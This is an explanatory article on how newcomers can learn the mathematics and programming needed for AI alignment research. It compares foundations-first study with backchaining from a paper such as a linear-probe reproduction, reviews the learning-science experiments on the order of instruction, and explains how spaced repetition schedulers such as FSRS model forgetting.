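# How to learn the technical background for AI alignment research

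## Four ways to study, and what alignment research asks people to know

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People come to it from mathematics, physics, computer science and software engineering, with different gaps in their knowledge. A mathematician may never have trained a neural network, and an engineer may have forgotten most of a linear algebra course. Universities have begun to teach the subject, and the Fields Academy in Toronto offers a graduate course in 2026–27 called "Mathematics for AI Safety". Many newcomers still try to learn independently, which is hard for people who lack structure and mentors, according to *AI safety technical research*, an 80,000 Hours career guide that dates largely from 2023.

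### Two choices and four strategies

Anyone who studies this way has to decide what to learn and in what order. They also have to decide how to practise the material so that they can still remember and use it months later.

Learners can order their study in two ways. *Prerequisite-first study* means learning the foundations in sequence, usually from courses or textbooks, before starting on research. *Backchaining* means starting from a target, such as a paper to reproduce, and learning only what it turns out to require. Young, who writes about self-education, draws the same contrast between starting with the basics and mastering a "criterion task", and thinks both have merit.

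Learning Subwiki's *Concept dependency tracking* pictures concepts as points in a graph, with an arrow from each concept to those that depend on it. A textbook is one way of ordering the concepts so that each comes after those it depends on. Someone who backchains starts at the target concept and follows the arrows backwards. If the target depends on nearly everything in the book, the two routes cover much the same material. They differ most when the target depends on only a small part of it. The textbook reader then spends time on chapters the target doesn't require, while the backchainer skips them but has to work out the order alone, with a fair chance of ending up in what one learner, quoted on the same site, calls "dependency hell".

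Some approaches combine these methods. *Depth First Learning* (Oliver, Bhupatiraji and colleagues, 2018) proposes studying machine-learning papers "down to their core conceptual dependencies", with exercises and reproductions in code. As in backchaining, the learner starts from the target, but someone else has already traced the dependencies. *Build knowledge base first or backchain*, a forum thread on preparing for alignment work, opens with a question about the best ratio of learning in advance to filling gaps, which is probably the more realistic way to frame the choice.

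The other two strategies concern practice. *Spaced repetition* means reviewing material at growing intervals, usually with flashcard software that schedules each review. A card answered correctly might come back after three days, then eight days, then three weeks. The best-known program is Anki. Turner (2021), in *Lessons I’ve Learned from Self-Teaching*, explains that the method is appealing because a learner can add the same number of cards every day while the average daily workload stays constant.

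*Exercise sampling* means doing some of a text's exercises, chosen deliberately or at random, and using the failures to decide what to study further. Suppose a learner tries eight of a chapter's forty exercises and fails two that both involve projecting one vector onto another. The learner rereads the pages on projection, then tries a few more problems of that type. *Learning math using a standardized test approach, part 2*, a programmer's post on the blog Red Green Code, argues that unless the mistake was careless, a missed question probably points to a weakness in a whole area, so studying the solution to that one problem is not enough.

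Either order of study can be combined with either way of practising, or with both. A backchainer can make flashcards from a paper, and a textbook reader can do every exercise or none. One contributor to *Build knowledge base first or backchain* thought that spaced repetition basically solves the problem of remembering isolated facts, but looked to bottom-up study for a sense of when to use which tool. The strategies do compete for time, since an evening of flashcards leaves less time for debugging an experiment.

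### What alignment work requires

Organisations that train and select alignment researchers publish what they expect of applicants. In 2025 and 2026, those expectations depended mainly on whether the work consisted of experiments or proofs.

MATS, a ten-week research fellowship based in Berkeley, describes its empirical track as its largest and as the most common entry point into technical AI safety research. For autumn 2026, it mainly required applicants to be able to plan experiments on language models or similar systems, run them, and quickly work out what to try next. That usually requires solid Python, "with and without AI coding tools", some comfort with the infrastructure for running models at moderate scale, and a sense of which experiments are worth running. MATS gives relatively little weight to degrees and seniority.

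ARENA, a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London, looks for good Python and some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants in its October 2026 course also had about eight hours of preparatory work, which included some linear algebra and PyTorch, a Python library for building and training neural networks. The AI company Anthropic required fluent Python for an early 2026 round of its research fellowship and treated experience with deep-learning frameworks as a bonus. It tells applicants for the January 2027 cohort that they don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier machine-learning experience.

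How much mathematics an experimenter needs depends on the experiment. For people who will study the internals of models, *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a researcher at the alignment organisation Timaeus, recommends basic linear algebra and quick tutorials on building model components from scratch. 80,000 Hours considers the mathematics generally much less important than programming and practical machine learning, but *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of eleven interviews, includes linear algebra, probability and calculus in the minimum background.

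Theoretical work requires more knowledge, and of a different kind. MATS wants applicants to its theory track to have "serious mathematical maturity", fluency with formal reasoning such as proofs, and the ability to write clearly about abstract ideas. Part of the job is finding the right formal statement of a problem, because often nobody has yet stated it precisely. One MATS mentor estimates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, since a person with little mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs and a person with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. Another MATS theory stream expects the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and a second version of that listing includes basic machine-learning engineering as an optional extra.

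The range of topics widens too. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a month-long course whose prerequisites add statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science to the usual three subjects and deep learning. Its day on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, shows the difference between empirical and theoretical work. Students can either program standard learning algorithms for small grid-shaped worlds or prove that some of those algorithms converge. Both options include the algorithm Q-learning, and a student could do the programming or the proof without learning to do the other. Wentworth's *Study Guide*, written for people who want to do theoretical work like his, covers even more topics.

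These are admission criteria, so they are better evidence of what selectors look for than of what researchers use day to day. The actual requirements can also be lower than the written ones. When a student with two calculus courses, a probability course, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis asked whether that was enough, Iliad replied that this background would probably have been enough for the April 2026 cohort, which accepted 16 of 40 applicants.

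### A newcomer and a linear probe

A newcomer who knows Python and school calculus might want to reproduce a paper that trains *linear probes* on a language model. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Nobody chose their meaning, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly.

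A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests what information a model's activations carry. Suppose the paper is about whether the activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. The researchers collect sentences with known answers, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a total, *z*. It converts *z* into the probability that the sentence is true with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, with just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.1, *z* is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0 and *p* is about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that the probabilities match the known answers as closely as possible. The researchers then try the probe on sentences that weren't used in training. If it gets 90% of them right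 where guessing would get 50%, that layer carries information that separates true sentences from false ones, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

The newcomer can already program but has a few things left to learn. The weighted sum is a dot product, which comes from linear algebra. The formula for *p* and the measure of fit come from probability. Training uses derivatives with respect to thousands of weights at once, while school calculus usually covers one variable. Getting the activations out of the model takes some PyTorch. ARENA covers linear probes in its first main week, after an optional week on the fundamentals of deep learning, so the amount to learn is not enormous.

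A probe with 4,000 weights and only 500 training sentences can almost always fit the training answers perfectly, even if those answers are random. Someone who knows this from linear algebra will distrust a perfect training score, while someone who has only copied the paper's code may well be pleased with it. Cases like this are central to the argument about foundations, because the code runs whether or not the person knows the linear algebra, which makes the gap in their knowledge easy to miss.

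### Terms from research on learning

*Retrieval practice* is recalling material from memory instead of rereading it, and psychologists call its benefit the *testing effect*. The newcomer who closes the paper and writes out the formula for the probe is practicing retrieval. The *spacing effect* is that people remember more when they spread the same amount of practice over several sessions. Spaced repetition software combines retrieval practice with spacing. *Interleaving* is mixing different types of problems in one session instead of doing each type in a block. A *worked example* is a problem shown with its full solution.

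*Transfer* is using something learned in one context on a different kind of question or problem. For instance, someone might recognise, in an unrelated project, that a model with more weights than examples may be fitting noise. That is much closer to what researchers need to do than training the same probe on another layer, which hardly counts as transfer.

Researchers usually report experimental results as an *effect size*, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. (*g* includes a small correction for small samples.) If one group practises by recall and averages 70 marks on a later test, another rereads and averages 64, and the standard deviation is 12, then *d* = (70 − 64)/12 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the recall group beats about 69% of the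 rereading group. The same six-mark difference would give *d* = 1 if the standard deviation were 6, so a large effect size does not always mean a large gain in knowledge.

A 95% *confidence interval* shows how uncertain any such figure is. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 50 people in each group, the interval around an effect size of 0.5 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. A *meta-analysis* averages the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger studies. This narrows the interval but doesn't correct faults that the studies share, and the average will be too high if journals prefer to publish successes.

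### What would count as success

If the newcomer's probe runs and matches the accuracy in the paper, that is a good week's work, but it doesn't show whether the study method succeeded. One test is whether the newcomer can still explain the probe six months later without looking it up. Another is whether they can apply what they learned to problems that look different. The last, and the reason for studying, is whether they produce research that other people can use. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others, since somebody can remember every definition and never find a question worth asking, and a productive researcher may look up the same formula every time.

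No single study measures all of this. A psychologist can randomly assign students to recall or reread a chapter and test them a week later, but can hardly assign people to a year of textbooks or a year of papers and count their discoveries. Research output also depends on mentors, computing power and the choice of project, so the effect of a study method would be hard to separate from these other influences. Small samples would be another problem. ARENA expected to admit around 30 people to its October 2026 course. If it had split them into two groups of 15 and found the same effect of 0.5, the confidence interval would have run from about −0.2 to 1.2, which is compatible with both no benefit and a huge one.

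The evidence therefore comes from several kinds of source, each with gaps. Theories of memory and instruction suggest why a method should work, but seldom how well. Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect, but most of them use students, short materials and delays of days or weeks. Records of long-term memory, including the logs of flashcard software, cover the months and years that experiments miss. However, they mostly measure recall, and the software logs come from people who chose to keep reviewing. Researchers' own accounts describe the whole route from first textbook to published work, but they come from people who succeeded, and nobody knows how those people would have done on a different route. Training programmes can follow larger groups, but they choose whom to admit. Iliad selects participants for its autumn 2026 programmes on "estimated mathematical strength",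 so if they later do good mathematical research, it will be partly because of what they knew before they arrived.

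## Whether to start from foundations or from a problem: theory and teaching experiments

The main theoretical case for learning foundations first comes from *cognitive load theory*, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s. Its premise is that *working memory*, where people hold and combine information while they think, can handle only a few new items at once, and only for seconds. This limit largely doesn't apply to familiar material, because long-term memory can supply a whole organised body of knowledge as a single item.

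### Why several gaps can cost more than their sum

Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, measure a task's complexity by counting its interacting *elements*. An element is anything a learner has to process, and elements interact when a learner can't make sense of one without the others. A task can therefore be difficult without being complex. Learning the chemical symbols takes a long time, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine, so the load at any moment is small. Rearranging *a*/*b* = *c* to find *a* is a shorter task with a much higher load. The learner has to see that multiplying the left side by *b* cancels the *b* underneath, that the right side must then be multiplied by *b* too, and that all this leads towards the goal. Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements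 for a novice and one for someone who already knows the procedure.

The exact numbers aren't very reliable. The same article assigns four elements to memorising the area of a parallelogram and only one to memorising the much longer expansion of sin(*A* + *B*), on the grounds that a student can learn its terms independently. Chen and colleagues accept that their counts are estimates that depend on a guess about what the learner knows, and that only very large differences are likely to show up in experiments.

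Still, the gap between 28 and one is large enough to matter for prerequisites. Suppose a reader can handle four new items at a time, and each unfamiliar term in a paper brings three. They can follow a sentence with one unfamiliar term, but not a sentence with two, which brings six items. The connections also grow faster than the items. If every item bears on every other, three items make three pairs and six make fifteen. (This is only an illustration, since Chen and colleagues count elements, not pairs.) A reader with several gaps also has a harder time working out which one caused the confusion.

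A reader can still start from a paper. The overload comes from facing all the gaps at once, and a reader can put the paper down, study one term until it feels like a single item, and come back. Chen and colleagues suggest that learners may have to memorise the parts of very complex material before they can combine them.

The theory also predicts that detailed explanation will stop helping once a learner knows enough. A novice solving an equation by trial and error has to think about the current state, the goal and many possible moves, including dead ends. A worked example removes that search. Someone who already knows the method gains nothing from this and has to spend effort checking the example against what they know. The example's advantage therefore shrinks as the learner's knowledge grows, and can become a disadvantage. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*.

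Expertise is specific to a topic, so a single rule for everything a person studies makes little sense when their background is uneven. A mathematician, for example, may be an expert in linear algebra and a novice in PyTorch, and would probably do best to skip the chapter on vectors and follow a step-by-step guide to extracting activations.

### Backchaining step by step

Backchaining is easy to describe as "learn what you need", but in practice it involves a definite procedure:

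1. Choose a target and decide what would count as finishing it, such as matching the probe accuracy in the paper.
2. Read the target and list each term, formula or tool that blocks progress.
3. Treat each item on the list as a target of its own and ask what blocks that.
4. Stop following a branch on reaching material that is already known. A good test is to do something with the material, because recognising a word is much easier than using it.
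5. Learn the items from the bottom up, return to the paper, and make a new list, since removing one obstacle often exposes another.

For a newcomer who knows Python and school calculus, the linear-probe paper has a small dependency graph. Each row of this table shows one item and the items it directly depends on.

| Item | What it directly requires |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the probe | The probe's formula; training; saved activations; a test on new sentences |
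| The probe's formula | Dot product; logistic function |
| Training | Log loss; gradient descent |
| Saved activations | PyTorch tensors; the layers of a language model |
| A test on new sentences | Python (known) |
| Log loss | Basic probability; logarithms (known) |
| Gradient descent | Partial derivatives |
| The layers of a language model | Dot product |
| Partial derivatives | Derivatives in one variable (known) |
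| Dot product | School algebra (known) |
| Logistic function | Exponentials (known) |
| PyTorch tensors | Python (known) |
| Basic probability | Fractions (known) |

The dot product is a good place to begin because it appears under two headings. The newcomer can then learn the logistic function, which turns the probe's total into a probability *p* that a sentence is true, and then log loss, which measures how badly *p* fits the known answer. For one sentence, the log loss is −log *p* if the sentence is true and −log(1 − *p*) if it is false.

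The training branch ends in a calculation that fits on half a page. The label *y* is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The derivative of the log loss with respect to a weight is (*p* − *y*) times the activation it multiplies. In the earlier example, activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.1 gave *p* ≈ 0.73. If the sentence is true, *p* − *y* is about −0.27, and the two derivatives are −0.54 and 0.27. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.854 and 0.473, the constant becomes −0.073, and *p* rises to about 0.76. A newcomer who can do this without looking anything up has finished the branch and can go back to the paper.

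The graph leaves out most of a first linear algebra course, including determinants and eigenvectors. It also leaves out why the newcomer should distrust a perfect training score from a probe with more weights than training sentences, which the newcomer does need to know. The procedure misses this gap because it finds only those that block the newcomer's progress.

### When foundations become cheaper

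A simple model shows what the choice depends on. The numbers are invented. Suppose a learner who studies foundations first spends 120 hours on them and then five hours on the background to each paper. A backchainer spends 40 hours on the first paper and 15 on each later one. After *n* papers, the totals are:

- foundations first: 120 + 5*n*
- backchaining: 40 + 15(*n* − 1) = 25 + 15*n*

The two totals are equal at *n* = 9.5. After nine papers, backchaining has taken 160 hours and starting with foundations has taken 165. After ten, the totals are 175 and 170, so starting with foundations takes less time overall from the tenth paper onward. But at ten hours a week, the backchainer finishes the first paper in four weeks, while the learner who starts with foundations needs twelve and a half.

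Fairly small changes in the assumptions move the crossing point a long way.

| Assumption | Foundations become cheaper at |
|---|---|
| The original figures | Paper 10 |
| Hidden gaps add four hours of later repair to every backchained paper | Paper 7 |
| After five papers the learner changes area; the foundations still apply, but the backchainer's next paper costs 40 hours again | Paper 8 |
| After five papers the learner changes area; the new area needs 60 more hours of foundations, but adds only 15 hours to the backchainer's next paper | Paper 15 |
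| Each later backchained paper costs two hours less than the one before, from 15 down to five | Never |

A change of research area therefore favours foundations if the learner chose general ones, such as probability, and backchaining if the learner studied a specialised subject that the new area doesn't use. The last row may be the most realistic for somebody who stays in one area, because papers on similar questions share prerequisites and the learner covers more of the graph with each paper. The 120 hours also help less if the learner forgets much of the material before using it.

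The model measures only hours, and it assumes that a reproduced paper is equally good whether the learner started from foundations or from a problem. Advocates of foundations would object to that assumption more than to any of the numbers.

### The argument from unseen opportunities

In *Advice on Upskilling*, Skycak objects forcefully to the plan of taking a job near mathematics and learning the mathematics when a problem requires it. He works for Math Academy, which sells online mathematics courses, including one for machine learning, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

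He thinks the plan can fail at four points. People without much mathematics often won't notice that a task is mathematical. If they do, they may not know which mathematics would help. If they know that, a manager may hand the task to a colleague who can do it sooner. And if there is no such colleague, a deadline may force them to use a clumsy method or give up the opportunity.

The first two points describe the blind spot in backchaining, which the probe with too many weights illustrates well. The other two concern workplaces and matter less to someone studying alone, although a fellow with ten weeks to produce a result might face a similar deadline. Skycak bases his argument on how he thinks such jobs go and gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

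He doesn't want people to learn all of mathematics first. He writes that someone heading for machine learning can probably skip abstract algebra but should know the calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics that tend to come up across the field. He objects to narrowing the list further to whatever one problem seems to require. He also advises readers to plan the broad journey top-down and carry out the small steps bottom-up, which is close to the five-step procedure above. The main disagreement is over whether to prepare for a whole field or a single paper.

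### Does prior knowledge speed up learning?

If foundations make later study easier, people who start with more knowledge should learn more from the same lesson. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. Test scores before and after a period of learning correlated at 0.53. That correlation alone doesn't show that people who knew more also learned more, because it would also be high if nobody had learned anything and the people who started ahead had stayed ahead.

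A better measure for this purpose is the *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieves. A student who goes from 20 to 60 marks out of 100 gains 40 of a possible 80, and one who goes from 80 to 90 gains 10 of a possible 20. Both have a normalised gain of 0.5, although the second has the higher final score. Across the 69 studies that allowed the calculation, the correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, also stresses the distinction between outcomes and gains, and contrasts it with the psychologist David Ausubel's claim that what a student already knows matters most.

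Although the average correlation is near zero, Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere from about −0.69 to 0.62. Knowledge can help people notice what matters and group new facts together, but it can also keep them using an old method or believing a misconception. Prior knowledge correlated with gains at 0.22 when the teaching included written instruction and at −0.19 when it didn't, though the second correlation was not reliably different from zero. People who learn mainly from books and papers may therefore benefit from prior knowledge more than pupils who have a teacher to fill in the gaps.

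Nine of the studies come closer to testing prerequisites, because they gave randomly chosen participants between five minutes and three hours of relevant teaching before the main lesson. Those participants scored higher afterwards, with a correlation of 0.39 between the extra teaching and the later score. But none of the nine reported how much scores rose from before the main lesson to after it, so they don't show whether the early teaching helped people learn more from that lesson or just gave them a head start. Participants in the whole meta-analysis were also young, about eleven on average.

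### Problem first or explanation first

Other experiments keep a lesson's content the same but change the order. One group of students tries a problem before hearing the explanation, and the other hears the explanation first. The best-known problem-first method is *productive failure*, which the learning scientist Manu Kapur developed. Students attempt a problem they haven't learned to solve, and usually fail. In an early study, before any teaching on the physics of motion, students had to decide from an eyewitness account whether a driver had been speeding. After the attempt, a teacher explains the standard solution by comparing it with what the students tried. The attempt is meant to bring out what students already know and show them what is missing, so that they listen to the explanation with a question in mind.

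Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 such studies in 2021. *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (Baumgartner, Daguati and colleagues, 2025) reports that trying the problem first in these studies improved conceptual understanding and transfer by *g* = 0.36, while students carried out procedures about equally well in either order. An effect of that size puts the average problem-first student ahead of about 64% of the other group. The benefit was larger when the lesson followed Kapur's design more closely, for example when the teacher built on the students' own attempts. Kapur was assessing his own method, and about half of the comparisons came from classroom studies in which the groups could differ in more than the order of the lesson. A related working paper, *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), examined 118 comparisons of different preparatory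 activities and found no significant overall benefit from giving students extra support while they worked on the problem.

Cognitive load theory predicts that novices will do worse if they start with the problem. He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025), in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, tested this with undergraduates at an American university, 367 in introductory biology and 138 in a more advanced biochemistry course. Both courses used the same material on noncovalent interactions, which are attractions between or within molecules that don't involve shared electrons. In each course, the researchers randomly assigned students to watch 26 minutes of video before a 25-minute problem session or to do the problem session first.

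The results were the opposite of the simple prediction. Among the beginners, the problem-first group scored 6.3 out of 24 on problems similar to those in the lesson, and the video-first group scored 5.1. Among the biochemistry students, the video-first group did better, by 10.7 to 9.5. Both differences were modest (*d* of about 0.3 and 0.25). The problem-first beginners also did better on the quizzes built into the video, which suggests that they got more out of it, while the problem-first biochemistry students did worse on them.

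He and colleagues note that the biochemistry students still hadn't learned to solve this type of problem, so a benefit from explanation first could be consistent with cognitive load theory, but that doesn't explain the beginners' results. The students also weren't randomly assigned to the two courses, and they differed in more than their knowledge of the topic. On less familiar problems, He and colleagues report no significant difference in either course. For the biochemistry students, however, the article prints *p* = 0.44 beside an *F* value that corresponds to about 0.04, so explanation first may have helped them on those problems too.

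Other tests of the role of prior knowledge disagree, so they don't show that theory has settled whether beginners should start with an explanation or a problem. According to He and colleagues, a study of 47 middle-school physics students found that starting with an explanation was better for novices and less effective for advanced learners. A study in a large university biology course found that starting with a problem helped students at every level, especially the weakest. An experiment with ten- and eleven-year-olds favoured starting with an explanation, particularly when the material was complex.

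Very little of this research uses the mathematics that alignment work requires. Only one of the studies in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis covered higher mathematics, and it found no difference between the two orders. Baumgartner and colleagues' own project is an exception. They worked for four years with a linear algebra course for mechanical engineers at ETH Zurich, adding ten optional exercise sheets for students to complete before the lecture on each topic. The first sheet asked students to compare seven systems of equations. Students could notice that an equation made by combining the others adds no information, and the lecturer then used this to introduce the rank of a matrix. The same idea helps explain the probe, since 500 sentences supply at most 500 independent equations for 4,000 weights.

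Exam results in the four years were better than in earlier years by *d* = 0.28 to 0.59. The pass rate rose from 56% to between 66% and 76%, a large improvement for sheets that took only about ten extra hours a year. Some of the improvement may have had other causes. There was no control group, the exam changed every year, and the lecturer who set the grading scale co-wrote the article. Students also earned a small grade bonus for taking part, which the researchers removed from the comparison but which may have led them to study more. Students who did more of the sheets got better marks, but this may be because diligent students generally do both.

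### Medical schools and problem-based learning

The experiments on productive failure are mostly short, but *problem-based learning* in medical schools offers evidence about whole courses. Students meet in small groups with a tutor, discuss a patient's case, decide what they need to know to explain it, study that material and return to the case. This is close to backchaining, except that students start from a patient's case instead of a paper.

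*Effects of problem-based learning* (Dochy, Segers and colleagues, 2003) pooled 43 studies from higher education, most of them in medicine. Students on problem-based courses were better at applying knowledge (effect size about 0.46) but knew somewhat less (about −0.22), though the negative result depended heavily on two studies. They also seemed to remember more of what they had learned. Strobel and van Barneveld's 2009 review of earlier meta-analyses similarly found that conventional courses did better on short-term tests of knowledge, while problem-based courses did better on long-term retention and practical skill.

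That looks like a reasonable exchange for a future researcher. But many of the comparisons were between different schools, or between students who had chosen different programmes, so the type of course wasn't the only difference. Medical schools also choose cases to cover a syllabus, so a student who studies fifty of them will meet most of the important diseases. By contrast, someone who reads ten papers on linear probes may never need an eigenvector.

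### The dispute over guidance

Researchers have argued about such methods for two decades. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) grouped problem-based learning with discovery and inquiry teaching, and argued that all of them make novices search for solutions, which uses up the working memory they need for learning. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that "minimal guidance" was the wrong description, because good problem-based and inquiry teaching includes a great deal of guidance.

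According to He and colleagues, Kapur later argued that many experiments favouring explicit instruction had compared it with problem-solving without any guidance or feedback. Productive failure always ends with an explanation, so those experiments don't count against it. Defenders of explicit instruction objected that some problem-first studies gave the two groups different materials or teachers. Both complaints are fair, which is one reason to give extra weight to experiments like He and colleagues', in which both groups received the same video and problem.

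The most recent exchange began in 2022, when Zhang, Kirschner, Cobern and Sweller accused science-education policymakers of ignoring controlled experiments that favoured explicit teaching. In *Let's talk evidence* (2023), De Jong and colleagues argued that the full literature favours inquiry for understanding concepts, and that the best approach often combines inquiry with explicit teaching, depending on the goal and on what students already know. Sweller and colleagues defended explicit instruction for novices in a 2024 reply.

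The two sides still disagree about whether the explanation or the problem should come first and which studies should count, but they agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Neither recommends giving beginners a hard problem and never explaining it. Neither position supports spending three weeks stuck on a paper without opening a textbook or asking for help.

### A teacher's problem and a learner's paper

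A lone adult who works back from a paper does at least learn in the same order as the students in these experiments, by trying something, discovering what they can't do, and then getting an explanation. Each pass through the backchaining procedure follows this order, so the results on productive failure offer some support for attempting a step before reading about it.

The differences are larger. The teacher picks a problem that students can start with what they already know and that leads to one particular concept. A research paper is written for other researchers and may assume a dozen concepts at once, so the argument about interacting gaps applies most strongly there. Even experienced teachers find it difficult to judge the right level. Baumgartner and colleagues revised their exercises after each of the first two years, and replaced one proof that students couldn't find with a task of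 putting its steps in order. A learner new to the subject is less able to judge the level. *Depth First Learning* offers ready-made routes to a paper, which provide some of the guidance a teacher would give.

The explanation also differs, because a teacher can address the mistakes students have just made, while a textbook author has to guess what mistakes readers will make. Students in the experiments got their explanation within days, however the problem session went. Somebody working alone has to decide when to stop trying and where to look for an explanation.

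The experiments also vary the order only within a lesson or, at ETH, within a week of a course, so they don't compare 120 hours of foundations with none. A reader could follow the problem-first order through a whole linear algebra textbook by attempting a problem before each chapter, without starting from a paper. The newcomer could do the same by training a probe on 500 sentences with random answers and spending half an hour trying to explain its perfect score before looking up rank.

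## How forgetting is modelled and how review software uses the model

A learner who studies foundations first may not use some of them for months, and will have forgotten part of the material by then. Spaced repetition software is designed to limit this forgetting. It predicts how quickly a person will forget each flashcard and schedules a review before the chance of recalling it falls too low.

### Forgetting curves

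The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first systematic measurements of forgetting in 1885, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn each list again. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 14 the second, he had saved 30%. The formula he fitted to his results gives savings of about 57% after 20 minutes, 30% after a day and 21% after a month, so most of the loss comes early.

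Popular versions of this curve usually show the chance of recall instead of savings, and draw it as an exponential, which falls by the same proportion in every equal period. In records from flashcard programs, recall often falls more slowly than that in the long run. Wozniak, who developed the early spaced repetition program SuperMemo, attributes this to the records' mix of easy and hard material. Suppose the chance of recalling one card halves every five days and the chance of recalling another halves every 50. The average chance is 72% after five days. An exponential falling from 100% through that point would reach 4% by day 50, but the actual average is 25%, nearly all of it from the easier card. A *power curve*, which flattens out over time, fits this pattern better.

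### From SM-2 to FSRS

For many years, Anki based its scheduling on Wozniak's SM-2 rule, from 1987. A card comes back after one day, then after another six. Each later interval is the previous one multiplied by an "ease factor" that starts at 2.5, which gives 15 days and then about 38. Poor answers lower the factor, and a failed card starts again at one day. Mojimori's *Spaced Repetition Algorithms*, a post on a flashcard company's blog, points out that the first intervals ignore the card's difficulty and that the formula is the same for everyone. SM-2 also doesn't estimate the chance of recall, so users can't set a target such as 90%.

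FSRS, the Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler, starts from that estimate. Its developer, Jarrett Ye, built it on a model with three variables, which Borretti, in *Implementing FSRS in 100 Lines*, defines as follows:

- *Retrievability* (*R*) is the probability that the learner can recall the card now.
- *Stability* (*S*) is the number of days *R* takes to fall from 100% to 90%.
- *Difficulty* (*D*) is a number from 1 to 10 for how hard the card is. Stability grows more slowly on difficult cards.

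In version 4.5, the forgetting curve is

*R* = (1 + (19/81) × *t*/*S*)^(−0.5)

where *t* is the number of days since the last review. When *t* equals *S*, the bracket comes to 100/81 and *R* is exactly 0.9, as the definition of stability requires. Solving for *t* gives the interval for any recall target:

*t* = *S* × (81/19) × (1/*R*² − 1)

A card with a stability of 10 days and a target of 90% therefore comes back after 10 days. With a target of 80%, 1/*R*² is 1.5625 and the interval is about 24 days.

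Each review changes the stability. In FSRS-5, which keeps the same curve, the new stability after an answer that the learner grades "Good" is

*S*′ = *S* × [1 + *a* × (11 − *D*) × *S*^(−*b*) × (e^(*c*(1 − *R*)) − 1)]

The default values are roughly 4.7 for *a*, 0.12 for *b* and 1.02 for *c*. If the card has a difficulty of 5 and the learner recalls it on day 10, its stability rises from 10 days to about 33. If the learner waits until day 24 and still recalls it, stability rises to about 58 days. The model represents the spacing effect by raising stability more when a successful recall follows more forgetting. If the learner fails to recall the card on day 10, stability falls to about two days and difficulty rises from 5 to 6.6.

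### Choosing a recall target

The learner chooses the target, and a higher target means more work. The last column of this table uses FSRS-5's default settings for a card that the learner first grades "Good" and never forgets.

| Recall target | Interval when *S* = 10 days | Average recall between reviews | Reviews in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 days | 97% | 8 |
| 90% | 10 days | 95% | 4 |
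| 80% | 24 days | 89% | 3 |
| 70% | 44 days | 82% | 2 |

Raising the target recall rate from 90% to 95% doubles the number of reviews. Lowering it to 80% saves fewer reviews than one might expect, because the learner now fails one review in five and each failure sends the card back to short intervals. The target applies to the day a card is due, so average recall is higher than the target. For a formula that a researcher can look up in ten seconds, 80% is probably enough.

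### Fitting the model to a person's reviews

FSRS-5 has 19 parameters, including *a*, *b* and *c*. Anki can fit them to a user's review log, much as training fits a linear probe. It calculates *R* for each past review from the card's earlier reviews, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the log loss.

A new card has no review history, so the program estimates its first stability differently. The pseudonymous writer Expertium explains that the program groups cards by their first grade (Again, Hard, Good or Easy). For each group, it finds the proportion that the user recalled at the second review after one day, two days and so on, then chooses the stability whose forgetting curve best fits those proportions. In the forum thread *Anki 26.08 Beta 1*, a user with about 1.5 million reviews reported that fitting took eight seconds, down from 140 in the previous version.

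The formulas have changed several times. Open Spaced Repetition's *SRS Benchmark*, by the group that maintains FSRS, compares the versions on logs from about 10,000 Anki users. It fits each version to a user's older reviews, then scores its predictions of the newer ones, about 350 million in all, by log loss (lower is better).

| Version | Main change | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| FSRS v4 | Power curve | 0.373 |
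| FSRS-4.5 | Curve with a new shape | 0.362 |
| FSRS-5 | Uses reviews from the same day | 0.356 |
| FSRS-6 | Fits the flatness of the curve to each user | 0.346 |
| FSRS-7 | Handles intervals in fractions of a day; more flexible curve | 0.344 |

The FSRS-6 change can change review intervals considerably at low targets. With an exponent of −0.15 instead of −0.5, and the constant adjusted to keep *R* at 90% on day 10, the interval for an 80% target would be about 34 days instead of 24.

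Anki adopted FSRS-6 in version 25.07, and a developer confirmed in the thread *Anki 26.05 Beta 1* that the name was "Still FSRS 6". FSRS-7 appears in the benchmark, but according to a June 2026 reply in *When will Anki integrate FSRS-7?*, it was unfinished and no one had yet asked to add it to Anki.

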